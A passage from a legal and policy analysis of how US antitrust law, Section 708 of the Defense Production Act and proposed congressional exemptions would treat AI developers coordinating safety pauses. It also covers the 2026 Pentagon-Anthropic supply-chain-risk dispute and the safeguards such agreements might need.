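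Opponents would reply that companies now slow down on their own. Anthropic has announced a delay of at least six weeks to a training run, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in September. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Sam Altman said, according to AP. The sponsor should still win this part of the argument, because a few weeks' delay by one company is a poor substitute for a longer pause by all of them, particularly if nobody outside the company can check the delay.

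It would have more trouble showing that a less restrictive agreement would not work. Felstead describes one alternative, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses, so the developers make no promises to each other. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a direct pact, but he warns that it still works like a coordinated restraint. Plaintiffs could also allege that the developers signed their contracts only because they knew their rivals would.

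Holland & Knight suggests that a court would view an agreement to slow development together very differently from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. An Attorney General who took the necessity test seriously might tell developers to try the joint research first, or to agree on more secure sandboxes. A sponsor would then need evidence that these measures would come too late or leave a specific danger uncontrolled.

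Evidence that a pacing agreement is necessary can also be evidence that it restrains competition. Felstead notes that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defecting make a pause effective but also establish the existence and terms of an agreement among competitors. If a sponsor left verification out of a proposed cap to reduce the harm to competition, the Attorney General could reasonably object that the cap wouldn't achieve its purpose. With verification, the cap might work, but it would then actually restrain competition.

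Opponents might also argue that the agreement is unnecessary because Congress could impose limits. According to Asianet Newsable, senators including Majority Leader John Thune were negotiating a bill that would require safeguards at developers of advanced AI. But the Attorney General should probably compare the agreement with alternatives available now, and a bill that hasn't passed doesn't require any safeguards. The opponents' argument would be stronger if Congress were days from a vote and the sponsor wanted a cap lasting five years.

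The Attorney General could find a pacing agreement necessary if its cap is short and tied to a particular danger. But the Justice Department should not copy its brief nuclear fuel notices, which don't discuss alternatives. It would need to explain publicly why an auditor, a joint research program and separate pauses were each inadequate.

### Existing routes without Section 708

Miller argues that developers are freer to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for most safety work, but the existing routes protect companies in different ways, and none does much to protect a joint slowdown.

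#### Business review letters

Companies can describe a planned collaboration to the Antitrust Division and ask whether it intends to sue. The division answers in a business review letter. It can refuse to answer, and it won't review conduct that is already under way. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions.

A favorable letter gives companies considerable protection against the Justice Department. The division can still sue if the collaboration harms competition, but according to its rules, it has never brought a criminal case after such a letter when the companies had disclosed everything. The letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, although Mondaq notes that a court may find the agencies' views persuasive.

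Developers might get an answer from the Justice Department quickly. In 2020, the department promised to answer requests about the pandemic within a week of receiving the information it needed, while FEMA's voluntary agreement took months. A plan to exchange warnings about escaped agents could be a good candidate for similarly fast review. For a compute cap, even a favorable letter would not be enough, because customers could still sue the developers for treble damages.

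#### The 2014 statement and the missing guidelines

The Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement on cybersecurity in April 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats between companies is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers information such as the signature of a piece of malicious code and the measures that block it, but not prices, output, customers or strategic plans.

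Developers could apply the statement fairly easily to a flaw that lets agents leave their sandbox. Mondaq doubts that it settles questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which seems right because a training schedule is a strategic plan. The statement also describes only how two agencies intend to enforce the law, so it does not bind a subscriber who sues for damages.

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which they had issued in 2000. Aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* quotes Ferguson's complaint that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark." In February 2026, the agencies asked the public whether to write new guidelines, PYMNTS reports, and they were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

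New guidelines might not help the largest developers much. The old ones included safety zones, within which companies could generally expect no challenge from the agencies. In a comment to the agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics recommended a zone for joint research by companies with up to 25 percent of the market. A safety agreement among all the leading developers would probably exceed that limit, and it would be much less useful if some of them stayed out to meet it.

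In September, Woodward's department was considering guidance specific to AI safety. It does not appear to have issued any by December 2026. Such guidance could make a necessity finding for information sharing harder, because developers would have less reason to fear a government lawsuit.

#### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed this law in 1984 to encourage joint research, and later extended it to joint production and standards bodies. It requires courts to judge covered ventures under the rule of reason and reduces what a successful plaintiff can collect, but it does not exempt anybody from antitrust law. If a venture notifies the Attorney General and the FTC within 90 days of its founding agreement, its members owe only the plaintiff's actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, for conduct the notice covers. A loss of $100 million would then cost them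 roughly that amount instead of $300 million. The limit also applies to claims under similar state laws.

Developers could use the act for a joint laboratory that studies why agents escape or builds better tests, but not for a compute cap. The act excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, unless the restriction is reasonably required to keep members from misusing each other's proprietary information. A compute cap would restrict what each developer trains on its own, for reasons unrelated to protecting that information.

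The provisions on standards are also limited, because they protect the standards body but not the companies that take part in it. If developers wrote a testing standard through such a body and customers successfully sued over it, the body might owe single damages while the developers still owed triple. Holland & Knight describes the act as giving "only partial protection," and it may give even less to agreements on pacing.

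#### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

This act exempts private companies from federal antitrust law, and from state laws consistent with it, when they exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures or help one another prevent or investigate an attack. Companies can also invoke the exemption against private plaintiffs, which makes it much more valuable than the 2014 statement.

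Companies may not use the act to fix prices, boycott anybody or exchange information about "future competitive planning." A developer could warn its rivals that agents are using a particular flaw to reach the internet, but it should not mention that it has postponed its next model as a result. The act also does not cover dangers that have little to do with computer security. If a developer found that its model could help someone make a pathogen, a description of that ability would probably not count as a cyber threat indicator.

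The act's protections are due to lapse on December 11, but banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035, as DiMolfetta reports. If Congress does nothing, companies will keep the exemption for what they shared before the deadline but lose it for anything they share afterward.

### An exemption written by Congress

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360. Regulators can promise restraint or publish their views, but only Congress can create an exemption. Members of Congress have already drafted one that expressly covers pacing.

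#### The Latta amendment

Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) in June of that year. It would let companies exchange information or assistance about a defined AI security risk. They could also coordinate strategies for "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI if they first sent written notice to the Attorney General and the FTC. The notice would have to describe the risk and the extent of the restriction.

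The defined risks include weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to one of the other three. This definition matches Amodei's worries far better than the term "national defense" does.

The procedure is also much less demanding than Section 708's. The amendment requires no sponsor, no federal employee at meetings, no necessity finding and no waiting period, so developers could start coordinating the same day they send their notice. Officials would have to keep the notice secret, so a subscriber might never learn that an agreement existed, whereas Section 708 requires a public finding.

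Companies would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted purpose. "Exclusively" still allows an insubstantial part of the use to be for another purpose. A developer that changed its marketing because it learned a rival's release date during the talks could lose its protection.

The wording on delay may have a gap. It protects companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, but doesn't expressly protect the delay itself. Read strictly, it would cover the companies' discussions but not the resulting compute cap. This was presumably unintended, because the notice must describe "the proposed restriction." The gap is still worth fixing, since customers would sue over the cap.

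The other uncertainty concerns the government's power to end the protection. The exemption would not apply if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts." Either could do so alone, so Ferguson, who can only advise under Section 708, would have something close to a veto. The text doesn't specify whether a determination made in June would also remove protection for the companies' conduct since January. If it did, developers could rely on the defense for months and then have one official cancel it retroactively.

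#### What happened to the proposals

The amendment does not appear to have become law. Five weeks later, on July 23, House members introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, with five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP. It is the House version of the Schiff–Banks bill. Sen. Banks's office (2026) published a supporter's statement thanking Latta for his leadership on the House bill, which suggests that his amendment had not settled the matter.

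Descriptions of that bill differ on how much it would protect. Just Security reads the Senate version as covering coordinated delay. A summary in The Reporter's *Sen. Banks introduce bill to help American AI companies combat Chinese espionage* mentions sharing threat information and coordinating defensive measures, and stresses that the bans on price fixing and monopolization would remain. A developer would want to know whether a delay counts as a defensive measure.

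By mid-September, senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed source, described the Schiff–Banks bill as already part of the defense bill. Including it in a draft would not make it law, so as of December 2026, developers should assume that they have no such exemption.

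| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 708 | Drafting and carrying out a government-sponsored agreement, possibly including a cap | Private side deals, foreign law, probably consumer protection claims | Permanent, but no AI agreement exists |
| Business review letter | A described plan, against suits by the Justice Department | State and private suits | Available on request |
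| 2014 joint statement | Sharing technical cyber threat information, as a matter of federal enforcement policy | State and private suits, anything about pace | No AI version issued |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, through the rule of reason and single damages | Liability for actual losses, limits on members' own research | Permanent |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Sharing cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | Other AI dangers, competitive planning | Expires December 11 |
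| Latta amendment | Sharing information about AI risks and coordinating delay after notice | Conduct that either antitrust agency rejects | Apparently not enacted |
| New exemption from Congress | Whatever Congress specifies | Foreign law and whatever Congress omits | Proposed for the defense bill |

The table lists three possible sources of protection for a compute cap: Section 708, the Latta amendment and a new law. Only Section 708 exists. A sponsor could use that fact to argue that a voluntary agreement is necessary, but only after showing that the cap itself is necessary.

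### The Chamber of Commerce's panel

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents their answers anonymously. Most rejected a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, and several suggested a business review letter.

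One contributor warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted Congress to regulate frontier AI in advance instead of letting developers cooperate. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, because of the risk of a "slippery slope" without it. The panel's views are useful evidence of what antitrust specialists think, but the panelists were a small group of volunteers chosen by a business lobby and may not represent the profession.

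In the most careful answer, the contributor warned against letting agencies and courts trade competition for safety, citing the engineers' case, in which the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition was dangerous. The contributor also worried that companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses for restraining trade. This is a strong objection to guidance that approves pacing agreements. It is much weaker against Section 708, where Congress has told officials to consider the national defense and has specified who must approve the result.

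The same contributor worried that an exemption would become obsolete as the technology changed. This is also less of a problem for a voluntary agreement, which the government can modify or terminate at any time. The panel's preference for guidance makes sense for shared warnings and tests. For a joint slowdown, though, guidance would still leave the developers open to lawsuits from their customers, a problem that supporters of guidance need to address.

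### Whether an exemption would protect incumbents

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to who would write the rules. He called Amodei's proposal the latest of several efforts by large Silicon Valley companies to shape regulation. If AI is as important as they claim, he wrote, its rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver." *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Some lawmakers have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS.

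A company can exclude a competitor without banning it. If the leading developers choose a test that their own models can pass, a rival with a different design may need a year to pass it. aicentral similarly argues that whoever helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, faced a new competitor made of plastic. They recruited more than 200 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. They said it was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust judgment against them, even though the code was about safety.

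The developers' main reply is that Amodei asked only for a narrow waiver. Their allies also argue that cooperation makes companies more accountable. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said in a statement published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026) that once companies can coordinate on threats without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent."

Gandhi's argument holds for threat warnings, which put little burden on a small developer and may help it a lot. It doesn't address Gomez's objection to pacing agreements, in which the companies would decide what others may have to accept. A narrow subject also doesn't guarantee that an agreement is harmless, since the vote in *Allied Tube* concerned a single product.

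Section 708 partly addresses Gomez's objection. A federal official would chair the drafting, and Cohere could submit its views and would have a reasonable claim to join through an American subsidiary. Under the Latta amendment, Cohere might never find out about the talks. Developers who want to rebut the charge that they are trying to shut out competitors would have a stronger case if they asked for the public procedure rather than the secret one.

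They also need an answer to Ferguson's complaint that they want regulation and an exemption at the same time. They could say that they need the exemption only until Congress sets limits, because a company that obeys a legal limit needs no agreement with its rivals. That would be more convincing if they agreed that their protection for joint limits would expire once Congress had imposed its own.

### The White House accord

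On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord that shows what developers will promise without any antitrust protection. Its promises about controls, auditors and board committees raise few antitrust problems, because each company can keep them on its own. AP reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already committed to them.

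Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls and audits. At the end of the pact, however, the companies commit that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices." This is their only firm commitment, and it is the one that would worry antitrust lawyers.

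Regular meetings are lawful if the companies stick to technical standards, but Nvidia's participation adds a risk. Nvidia sells the others the chips they use to train models, so a discussion of safe amounts of computing power could turn into one about how many chips each company buys. Under Section 708, a federal employee would attend to stop that. AP's account of the accord mentions no such supervision, only a plan for a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise."

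The President's signature doesn't give an agreement immunity if the parties haven't followed the procedure Congress set. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued that federal officials knew about and approved their program. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress set for getting it. AI developers who agreed on a compute cap at one of their regular meetings would be in much the same position.

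The accord also makes the necessity finding harder. If the companies have already promised to develop common standards together, an Attorney General can ask what a voluntary agreement would add. The sponsor could answer that the accord is unenforceable and contains no tests, thresholds or deadlines. That would be a fair answer if the signers have produced little after several months of meetings. If they have produced a good testing standard by then, the sponsor would do better to leave that standard out of the voluntary agreement and use Section 708 only for the limits on development that the companies' lawyers would not let them discuss.

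## What participants would give up in independence from government

Developers who used Section 708 to agree on limits would have to work under close government supervision. Shipping lines and uranium companies gave up little independence by accepting such supervision, because they already depended heavily on federal contracts or licenses. AI developers would give up more. They sell mostly to the public, and some of them argue openly with the government about how it should use their models.

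### Membership, agenda and meetings

The sponsor's written proposal names the intended participants, who can hold a decision-making meeting only if the sponsor calls or approves it. For meetings held to carry out an agreement, FEMA's rules also require the sponsor to send a proposed agenda to the antitrust agencies. The sponsor can therefore avoid a subject by never scheduling it.

Suppose several developers want a common test of whether a model is reliable enough to choose military targets. A government sponsor that wants to buy such a model might not call a meeting to set the test. Each developer could still run its own test, and together they could petition Congress. But if they met without the sponsor to agree on a standard, they would have no defense under Section 708.

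A sponsor could also leave out a developer that had criticized it. The other members would have a selfish reason to object, because they could lose their own antitrust defense. The statute requires participants to be reasonably representative of the industry, and a plaintiff could argue that an agreement on frontier models failed this condition if it excluded one of the leading developers.

### Safety concerns outside national defense

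An agreement has to help provide for the national defense, so its members would spend their meetings on national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Harm to users' mental health does not fit that purpose easily, nor does the use of AI to watch a country's own citizens, which a defense agency might want.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. A sponsor who followed that policy might welcome a test of whether a model can break into a power company but show little interest in testing whether it deceives the people who train it.

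Developers could still work on the neglected subjects alone or through their own forum. But lawyers would be more comfortable with cooperation that has an antitrust defense, so a company might assign its safety staff to that work first. A sponsor could reduce this problem by including loss of control over AI in the agreement's purpose, as long as it explained the connection to critical infrastructure.

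### Records and the FTC's investigation

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation concerned AI safety and had been under way for weeks. The FTC would have a right to inspect the records that developers must keep under a voluntary agreement.

FEMA's rules do not restrict what the FTC may do with records it inspects. An investigator could read an engineer's email about a failed safety test and use it in a case about misleading advertising. The antitrust defense would probably not help the developer, since it does not seem to cover consumer protection claims.

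This loss is smaller than it may appear because the FTC can already demand documents from a company it is investigating. But a company can ask the agency to narrow or cancel such a demand, whereas a participant in a voluntary agreement has promised access in advance. The greater danger may be that engineers become less candid. They may write fewer messages if they expect investigators to read them, and an agreement to share warnings depends on people writing things down.

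### Protection that officials can withdraw

The Attorney General or the sponsor can end an agreement at any time without giving a reason, so a developer that relied on a compute cap would have cause to avoid annoying either of them. Participants keep their antitrust protection for what they did before the agreement ended, which limits the threat. However, a developer that believed the cap was preventing a disaster might well avoid criticizing other government policies to keep the cap in place.

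None of the agreements in shipping, medicine, oil or nuclear fuel seems to have ended because a participant criticized the government. A dispute over a military contract is the best evidence of how the Trump administration treats an AI developer that publicly disagrees with it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

#### The ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the arrangement broke down. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough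 for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies and the military's partners from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

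Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for those that relied on it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defense. The formal designation followed on March 3. The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it could.

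OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the same day as Hegseth's announcement. Altman said it preserved two similar principles: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) explains that OpenAI relied on technical safeguards and its own staff working alongside the government's, whereas Anthropic had wanted contractual bans. The paper asks whether the Pentagon objected to the limits themselves or to a supplier's insistence on independent control over them. By July, OpenAI was saying that its contracts also contained such bans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

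The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, makes a serious argument that a company may decline the military's business but cannot become part of its systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." Elected officials, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. This supports changing suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help with, but it does little to justify forbidding a defense contractor to use Claude for unrelated work.

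#### Two courts, two answers

The government designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it. Emil Michael wrote in the official memorandum that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin thought this email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

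The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The statute in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might "manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation even if the motive is good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

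The courts can differ on the statutes without contradicting each other, but they also disagree about the facts. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because of the contract dispute, not its speech, and noted that the Pentagon had tolerated its advocacy for years. That tolerance is good evidence that advocacy alone did not cause the break. Lin's evidence better explains why the government went so far beyond changing suppliers. The contract dispute probably caused the break, and the public criticism probably made the punishment harsher.

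#### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Pentagon officials expected to move all classified AI work off Claude by October. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

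Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

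#### What the dispute means for a voluntary agreement

The dispute did not end Anthropic's work with the government. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using its Mythos model. On December 3, White House officials met with Anthropic and the other companies that had signed the September accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

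Anthropic could also afford to fight the measures. It told the court that they might cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. But the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. A start-up whose largest customer was a defense contractor might have accepted the Pentagon's terms within the three days.

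The civilian agencies' conduct should worry developers more. The Commerce Department and Homeland Security, the two most likely sponsors of an AI agreement, had no dispute with Anthropic over weapons. Yet in early March, Commerce offices removed Anthropic's products and Homeland Security ordered its staff's access to them blocked. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. If these agencies had been sponsoring a safety agreement at the time, Anthropic could not have relied on them to keep the President's dispute out of the agreement.

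### How Section 708 differs from the power to compel

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the same law under which the Pentagon now wants munitions makers to cooperate voluntarily. Because the Act also lets the government compel companies, a developer might reasonably question how voluntary an agreement under it would be.

Section 708 agreements are legally separate from the government's power to compel companies. That power comes from Title I of the Act, and disobeying a Title I order can be a crime. Section 708 does not require companies to join an agreement or penalize them for leaving one. The President has the same Title I powers over a company whether or not it joins.

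Title I also has limits that matter to AI developers. According to Rozenshtein, both sides would have had plausible arguments if the Pentagon had demanded the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, but demanding that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards looks much more like ordering a new product. Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply. Presidents have hardly used their broader power to allocate goods and services since the Korean War, so a court would have few precedents to follow.

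Officials can still pressure developers despite the legal separation. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. He quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge: "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." A sponsor could invite a developer to join an agreement while another official mentioned Title I, and Section 708 would not make that invitation improper.

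An agreement could also make compulsion easier by giving officials information. To order a developer to supply computing power, the government has to know who has some to spare, and officials would learn this through an agreement on emergency response. The last stage of the sealift agreement explicitly relies on the government's compulsory powers under Title I. Developers should check whether a draft agreement contains a similar provision.

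Congress could weaken the threat by letting Title I lapse on December 11, but the government has other ways to pressure developers. In June, export controls barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A developer that joins no voluntary agreement is just as exposed to such measures as one that does.

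### The ties that already exist

Developers have already given up some independence through other arrangements, so the cost of Section 708 is only what it would add.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, makes a separate agreement with each developer. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed with CAISI's parent agency, gave officials access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require public reporting of test results, and not every frontier developer had signed one. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models, possibly through CAISI.

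Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, creates a second channel, with a larger role for the security agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides which models are "covered frontier models." Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

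The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It does not mention antitrust law, and it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer that discussed another company's release date in the clearinghouse could not cite the order as an antitrust defense.

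The Congressional Research Service warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models, and that the sensitive details collected in federal systems could attract attackers. A voluntary agreement would carry the same risks, but the companies would keep most of its records unless officials asked for them.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | What a developer gives up | Antitrust defense |
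|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Commerce Department | Access to its models for testing | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Several agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models count | Up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners | None |
| White House accord | White House task force and the companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and review by a board committee | Probably none |
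| Section 708 agreement | Sponsor, under the Attorney General's supervision | Control of joint meetings, and access to five years of records | Yes, if the company proves every element |

The accord has become somewhat more demanding since September. At the December 3 meeting, according to CNA, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027.

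If a developer already takes part in all three arrangements, Section 708 would give the government little new information about the developer's models but a great deal about its dealings with rivals. That is reasonable, because antitrust law exists to police those dealings and the other arrangements do not protect them from antitrust liability.

### Whether the safeguards are enough

Supporters of Section 708 can reply that participation is voluntary and that developers can leave by written notice. This protects them from a sponsor who makes unreasonable demands within the agreement. It offers less protection against retaliation outside the agreement, as when Anthropic used its freedom to decline the Pentagon's terms. A developer that left would still have to keep its records and would lose the defense for further coordination with rivals.

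The Attorney General must approve an agreement, which limits a sponsoring department's ability to use it for its own ends. If the Pentagon proposed a safety agreement that required members to drop their restrictions on military use, the Antitrust Division could ask what that had to do with the stated purpose. But the Attorney General also works for the President, so the approval is a poor check on the White House, which issued the order to stop using Claude.

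Public notices, open meetings and annual reports to Congress would make abuse harder to hide. They would help less if the sponsor closed many meetings, which is a risk because an AI agreement would involve many classified subjects and trade secrets. The reports can also arrive long after the event. Even so, Lin could rely on Trump's and Hegseth's posts because they were public, and a sponsor that ended an agreement after a participant gave a critical interview would leave similar public evidence.

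A developer punished for its speech could also sue under the First Amendment, regardless of Section 708. Lin's ruling would help its case but the D.C. Circuit's would not, so its chances may depend on whether the full D.C. Circuit rehears Anthropic's case. A lawsuit would be slow either way. Anthropic won its first order within three weeks but was still in court nine months after the ultimatum.

### When companies steer the sponsor

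Companies may also gain too much influence over the government. Frontier developers know far more about their models than most officials do, and a sponsor that depends on them for information may come to share their view of what is reasonable.

The history of Executive Order 14409 gives some grounds for concern. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected, and signed a narrower version in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline in the earlier version would slow product releases, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes. Companies that can shorten a review of their own products before anyone has tried it could probably also soften a safety test in an agreement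 they help to write, even though they are entitled to lobby and may have been right about the delays.

Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future military technology, raises the problem more directly. Hegseth commissioned it on September 30, 2026, and its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is a frontier developer, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued in November, alleging that the project violates the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on public meetings, records and balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records. She has not yet decided whether the project broke the law.

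The watchdog groups could not bring the same suit against a properly run voluntary agreement, because Section 708 exempts it from that law. They could still sue over a wrongly closed meeting or a withheld record, but not over the balance of outside interests. The requirement that participants be representative of the industry protects smaller companies rather than the public.

Government control and company influence can occur together. A sponsor might give developers the weak safety test they want, while the developers stay silent about a surveillance program the sponsor wants. Neither would have a reason to complain, so terms that only protect the companies from the sponsor would not be enough.

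### Terms that would lower the costs

The sponsor should be a civilian department. The Pentagon buys AI for military use, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, described by the Congressional Research Service, requires national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. As sponsor, the Pentagon would supervise limits on products it is under orders to obtain. Homeland Security may be a slightly better choice than Commerce because Commerce imposed the export controls on Anthropic, though Commerce has CAISI's testers. Both departments quickly followed Trump's order against Anthropic, so developers should not expect a civilian sponsor to resist the President.

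An advisory committee with outside members would help with both kinds of risk. The sponsor could set one up under subsection (d), with academics, security researchers and consumer groups who have no contracts with the sponsor or the developers. The committee should see the test results before the sponsor decides what they mean, and publish its advice. If the sponsor weakened a test after a private meeting with one developer, the committee could object.

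The sponsor should also publish minutes of every meeting within a fixed time, perhaps thirty days, removing only classified material and trade secrets. A member that disagreed with a decision could attach its reasons. Published minutes would be more useful than a transcript that a journalist has to request, and a deadline would make it harder to delay releasing embarrassing minutes.

The agreement could limit how the government uses participants' records, much as Executive Order 14409 allows for restrictions on how the government uses a developer's model. The sponsor could promise not to use what it learns to prepare Title I orders, and the FTC could promise to use the records only to supervise the agreement unless they show fraud or a crime. FEMA's rules would void a clause that stopped the FTC from inspecting the records, but a promise about how the FTC uses them afterward would not obviously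 conflict with those rules. The FTC might still refuse to make that promise during an investigation.

The power to end the agreement is the hardest to limit, because the statute gives it to both the sponsor and the Attorney General without conditions. They could still promise to give written reasons and thirty days' notice except in an emergency, and not to end the agreement or remove a member because of public criticism or a refusal to sell to the military. A court might not enforce that promise, but if officials broke it a week after a developer criticized the President, the developer would have much better evidence of retaliation.
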